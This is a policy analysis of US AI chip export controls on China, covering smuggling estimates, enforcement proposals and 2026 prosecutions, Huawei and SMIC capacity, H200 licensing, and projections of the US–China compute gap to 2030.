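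The 2025 paper goes further and proposes that anyone who moves more than 100 restricted chips abroad, or sells them to a foreign buyer, should have to notify BIS within about a month, so that officials have a record of where the chips went. Insiders who reported violations would receive a share of the fine, as they do under a Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays 10 to 30 percent. The paper also proposes that Congress raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million. Grunewald and Fist calculate that fines for 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase.

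They also want chips built so that their location can be checked. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a query and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. An owner who has passed the chip on will not answer, so the method can't recover a smuggled chip. But BIS would learn which chips had gone missing and who had bought them, and it knows neither today.

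In *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, Grunewald concludes that the United States should "strengthen, not weaken" its controls. A critic can accept all his facts and conclude the opposite. BIS's enforcement budget fell in real terms for years while its duties grew. If the controls work only with much better enforcement, they depend on something Washington has long failed to provide, and they should be judged by how the government actually enforces them.

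Triolo concludes from this that the controls are too broad to enforce. He would have BIS stop spending money on trying to prevent the smuggling of A100s, A800s and H200s, and watch only a narrow set of the newest chips, updating that set as newer ones come out.

The best evidence for his view comes from the H20. When the US government stopped sales of that chip in April 2025, buyers turned to the black market, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China by July. Epoch AI notes that black-market demand seemed to fall once the government lifted the ban. Lawful sales of an older chip can evidently replace some smuggling. It would also be odd to pursue H200 smugglers now that the United States has agreed to license that chip.

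But a legal H200 adds as much to China's compute as a smuggled one. Triolo himself argues that Chinese firms can get "good enough" results by using more chips that are less advanced. If he is right, supporters of the controls have reason to care about older chips too. A narrower list would also leave an incentive to smuggle the chips still on it. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the newest at the time.

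The supporters' other good reply is that a leaky control can still keep a lot of compute out of China. Even in Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. At the top of Epoch's range, though, smuggling would have supplied most of the AI compute inside China by the end of 2025, and it would be hard to describe the controls as merely leaky.

### The cases of 2026

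In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, put the value of the servers at $2.5 billion or more. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, but other passages imply that at least half of the total did.

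One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, October 2026). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The plea is good evidence that there was a scheme, but weaker evidence of its full size. In August, Taiwan indicted nine more people over server exports to China, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

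The allegations against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, are less settled. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inspections found about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, and without them its alleged total would fall by about 40 percent. On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

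US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. If the suspicion was serious, two years is a long time to leave one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers in the region off the trade blacklist, which supports the complaint about weak enforcement.

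The largest claim comes from the consultancy SemiAnalysis. On December 4, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the firm's earlier claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That would be about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including the server and cooling. It would be more than Epoch AI's median estimate, though it also covers most of an additional year.

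Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it shipped them. If a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, China records it as an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan records it as an export to Malaysia. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. SemiAnalysis infers from the prices that a large share contain AI chips, since the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each.

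SemiAnalysis puts the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would use less than half a gigawatt. The trade figures are therefore good evidence of a large flow of chips, but the rest of SemiAnalysis's 1.5-gigawatt estimate depends on data that it sells to subscribers or gets from private sources.

### The rule on remote access

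The November 2026 rule extended the controls to rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that since November 19 exporters have needed a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Compute is significant if it exceeds a combined processing score of 12 million across linked data centres. That equals about 2,400 A100s, which score 4,992 each, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above this limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers based in the United States.

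Morrison Foerster considers its claims about whether some earlier rental arrangements were legal to be contestable. Some remote access also remains open. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

The rule's origins do little to ease worries about BIS's capacity. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. BIS now has to enforce a rule that depends on who rents chips in data centres around the world, which is harder to check than where servers were shipped.

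Companies still reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. That fits Grunewald and Fist's argument that a few companies can close most of the routes once the government gives them a reason to. It also delays sales to lawful buyers in those countries, the kind of harm to American business that Triolo objects to.

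## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Critics argue that the controls have helped build the industry Washington wanted to hold back. Domestic substitution, the replacement of foreign chips and tools with Chinese ones, has clearly advanced since 2022. But to prove that the controls backfired, critics have to show that they made China try harder, that the extra effort produced more and better chips, and that those chips outweigh what the controls kept out. Allen accepts that China is trying harder but still thinks the controls have left it with much less compute. Both can be true, because a country can double its chip output and still have less compute than if it had been free to buy foreign chips.

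### Triolo's case

A Chinese chipmaker that can buy American equipment has little reason to risk its production on an untried Chinese machine. Once BIS bars the American machine, the chipmaker has to use the Chinese one and help make it work. Triolo therefore calls every restricted factory a "technology incubator" for Chinese toolmakers. Memory factories are the easiest place to start because they don't need the most advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon), and toolmakers can apply what they learn there to logic chips. He says some Chinese toolmakers now compete with American firms outside China.

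American toolmakers lose sales that would have paid for research. Triolo quotes a New York Fed study of April 2024, which concluded that "export controls impose significant costs on domestic firms", and a CSIS study of November 2024, which warned that the controls could speed up China's relative gains. Neither quotation settles the matter, because the first covers costs to American companies but not what the country got in return, and the second describes only a possibility.

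In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue that the controls briefly set China back and then prompted an all-out drive for self-sufficiency. One of their examples is CXMT, whose growth raised China's share of the world memory market from almost zero to 5 percent in five years, though about half of that period came before the October 2022 controls. They concede that controls on equipment may work better than controls on chips, because the machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain.

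Triolo thinks the 16-nanometre limit on equipment was outdated from the start and is even harder to defend now that the United States has agreed to sell China the H200, which TSMC makes on a 5-nanometre process. But there is a case for restricting machines more tightly than chips, because a machine can make chips for years, while a finished chip adds a fixed amount of compute.

He thinks the memory controls backfired worst. They made it harder for Samsung and SK hynix to expand their factories in China, and slowed CXMT and the storage chip maker YMTC, just as AI data centres pushed demand for memory to record levels. Both Chinese companies are still booming, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). They might have grown faster without the controls, but it is hard to argue that the controls crippled them.

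The most serious harm on Triolo's list is China's retaliation. On April 4, 2025, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which go into cars, electronics and all American missile guidance systems. Triolo expects the United States to spend hundreds of billions of dollars and many years replacing part of that supply. He blames the chip controls, but they were at most one cause, because President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs two days earlier. China's expansion of the licensing that October fits his account better, since it came ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies that listed firms own. Both governments later suspended those steps. American officials who want to tighten the chip controls now have to consider that China could restrict rare earth exports in response.

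### Allen's reply

Allen dates China's push for self-reliance to April 2018, when the United States cut off American chip sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken sanctions on Iran. ZTE stopped production and nearly went bankrupt. Allen's CSIS paper *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* reports that Beijing added $35 billion in 2019 to a national chip fund it had started with $21 billion, and in 2020 told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry. A senior US official told CSIS that even before the October 2022 controls, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven."

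Allen's best example is YMTC. He told a Senate subcommittee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that the company began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time, even though no significant American control applied to the company yet.

This shows that the October 2022 rules did not start the drive. Earlier export controls may still have contributed, since the ZTE ban was one, and Triolo counts the damage from 2019. Allen told the senators that the controls did increase China's desire for its own equipment, but that progress "depends upon more than just desire".

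Allen points to solar cells and electric cars, which China came to dominate without any American controls. The Chinese company Naura is a domestic leader in equipment for making both solar cells and chips, but China dominates only the solar industry. Allen attributes this difference mainly to the far greater complexity of chipmaking tools. He also cites a 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research, which expected China to beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but said it might miss those for equipment and materials. This evidence weakens the idea that China innovates only under pressure, but China's eventual dominance of solar leaves open the possibility that it will catch up in chipmaking tools in the long run.

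In his view, substitution is slow because China lacks equipment. SMIC reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML in April 2018 and never received it, and it has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. Before October 2022, foreign suppliers also helped Chinese customers install, repair and troubleshoot their machines, and sometimes did contract research for them. The controls ended that help for advanced production. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that chips are the hardest industry for China to build domestically because the tools are the most complicated machines ever made.

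China is also trying to build its own advanced lithography machines. In December 2025, Kuo and Triolo discussed a Reuters report that China had cracked the technology behind ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines (Kuo, 2025, *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*). Epoch AI doesn't expect China's efforts to succeed until after 2030.

Allen responds to the concern about lost revenue by arguing that demand moved elsewhere. If a factory can't be built in China, someone builds it in Taiwan or the United States and buys the same tools. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company models world demand for silicon wafers and doesn't much care where the factories are. China also kept buying, but shifted towards older kinds of equipment. Allen's argument is good for ASML, which has no competitor in its most advanced machines. It is weaker for American firms whose tools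 Chinese companies are learning to copy, because a Chinese factory that switches to a domestic supplier may never switch back.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC manufactures most of the new ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The Commerce Department had put the 2025 figure at 200,000, and McGuire thought that number was credible, so officials may have badly underestimated Huawei.

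Much of the 2025 output was not Chinese, though. When analysts took apart Huawei's best chip of that year, the 910C, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei had reportedly used shell companies to get about 2 million of those processors out of TSMC, enough for a million 910Cs at two per chip. The 2026 total depends on foreign parts as well:

| Ascend model | Units in 2026 (Epoch AI's estimate) | Memory |
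|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Fewer than one in six of these chips would use Chinese HBM. All 1.5 million together come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

The quality of Huawei's chips has fallen as the company has turned to Chinese suppliers. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect, and SMIC produces more defects than TSMC, so Huawei shrank each of the two processors in its new chip, the Ascend 950, from about 665 square millimetres to 400. The 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as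 fast as Huawei's in 2027.

Huawei was once much closer to Nvidia. In 2019 it released a 7-nanometre AI chip, made by TSMC, a year before Nvidia released one. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. This is some of the best evidence that a control held back Chinese hardware, but that control came two years before the rules that the two camps mostly argue about.

SMIC may no longer be the main obstacle. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips.) Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend processors. But SMIC is slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes eight months to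 turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

Memory is the tighter limit. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 ban, enough for one to two million Huawei Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even that low figure assumes CXMT raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and Downing found in November 2026 that no Chinese maker was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but doesn't name the supplier.

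*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has also moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, while admitting that supply cannot keep up with demand. The earlier launch will help little if Huawei lacks the memory to put in the chips.

Chinese chips do better at serving users than at training, partly because memory speed often matters more than processor speed when a model is producing an answer. The chip has to read the model from memory repeatedly as it generates each word. Epoch AI guesses that the 950DT, which moves 4 terabytes per second, is priced at $20,000. A B300 moves 8 terabytes per second and costs about $40,000, so at those prices the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* also finds that domestic chips are competitive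 for serving users but fall short in training.

When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, the run failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. But the gap between the two may narrow. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that developers had begun to train some models on Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, the controls could help narrow the gap by pushing more work onto Ascends, which exposes faults in Huawei's software that Huawei then fixes. This is Triolo's incubator argument applied to software, and Nvidia's own software improved in much the same way.

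### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Selling American chips to China might keep it dependent on them, if denying them pushes it to make its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used this argument to support sales of the H20 and the H200. They argued that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for them, and that Huawei will lose customers.

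The H20 was the first test. In July 2025, as the United States was reopening sales of the chip, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoor" security risks, according to a timeline in Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). Triolo thinks Beijing also told companies not to buy the H20 and was annoyed by American talk of keeping China "addicted" to US technology.

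On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on January 13 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. TechBriefly's *Nvidia mandates full upfront payments for H200 orders in China* (2026) explains that, besides the tariff and testing in the United States, applicants must show that there are enough chips for American buyers. Triolo doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies accept some of the conditions, such as disclosing their customers.

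Beijing resisted imports of Nvidia's H200. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* cites a Reuters report that officials had told customs to keep the chips out and companies to buy them only when necessary. The US Commerce Department later cleared ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). By August 18, 2026, ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 10,000 each and kept most of them in Hong Kong, according to AlgeriaTech.

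At the start of December 2026 the United States still allowed H200 licences, but its policy was becoming stricter. Tao reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, promised tighter controls if officials confirm that some of the most advanced chips have reached China, and stricter procedures for selling the next generation.

The episode counts against the dependence argument. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government was willing to go without them, much as Allen had predicted when he told the Senate that no American policy would persuade China to give up on self-reliance. A critic can answer that the offer came years too late, after two bans had led Beijing to distrust American supply. That may be right. If so, the controls did lasting damage to the American position in China, and lifting them now would not undo it.

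### A sliding scale or denial

Triolo sets out three options: sell China no advanced AI hardware or chipmaking equipment, keep the existing thresholds, or return to the kind of sliding scale that Sullivan dropped in 2022, which would keep China a set distance behind. He prefers the sliding scale, with additional safeguards. Under it, American firms would keep their Chinese revenue and some view of what Chinese developers are doing, and BIS would no longer have to respond each time Nvidia redesigns a chip to fit the rules.

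How much this would give China depends on which chips officials use as the baseline. Triolo would use Nvidia's newest chips, so China would get better hardware every year regardless of Huawei's progress. Some officials have instead wanted to sell China only chips slightly better than its own best. McGuire objects that this approach gives American companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are, and he accuses Huang of doing so by saying China was "nanoseconds behind".

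The argument for denying China chips is based on quantity. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so these would equal about 3 million H100s, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire 2026 output. Even if Huawei would have made no chips without the controls, denying China the H200s would have left it with less computing power that year. Triolo told Kuo that the H200 was "certainly better than what most companies in China have access to", but denied that it would give China a strategic advantage.

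Heim has argued that memory and equipment may matter more than the decisions on the H20 and H200. Epoch AI's figures support him on memory and weaken the case for Triolo's proposal to lift the memory controls altogether. HBM, Huawei's worst shortage, is made of stacked DRAM, so equipment that helps CXMT make better DRAM would also help it relieve that shortage. Triolo's case is stronger for YMTC's storage chips, because Huawei is not limited by its supply of them. BIS could loosen the controls on storage chips while keeping those on DRAM.

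### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group has estimated how looser and stricter policies would affect the compute gap, which it measures as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the looser scenario, the US government bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. In the stricter one, it blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which would raise the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12.

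| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Supporters of the controls can point out that strict enforcement leaves a wider gap in every column, while critics can respond that the 2030 result depends more on China's own factories than on American policy, and that the policy affects those factories. If Triolo is entirely right that strict enforcement makes Chinese output grow quickly and bargaining keeps its growth slow, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy.

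Under strict enforcement, though, China would reach that point with a large chip industry of its own, while under the bargain it would still be renting compute that Washington could cut off. But strict enforcement would also have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027. Whether it is the better policy depends on how much a few years' lead in AI matters. According to Rhodium, supporters of the strictest controls think such a lead could be decisive, because AI may soon be able to build its own successors, while Huang and others expect more gradual progress, which would give China's chipmakers time to catch up.
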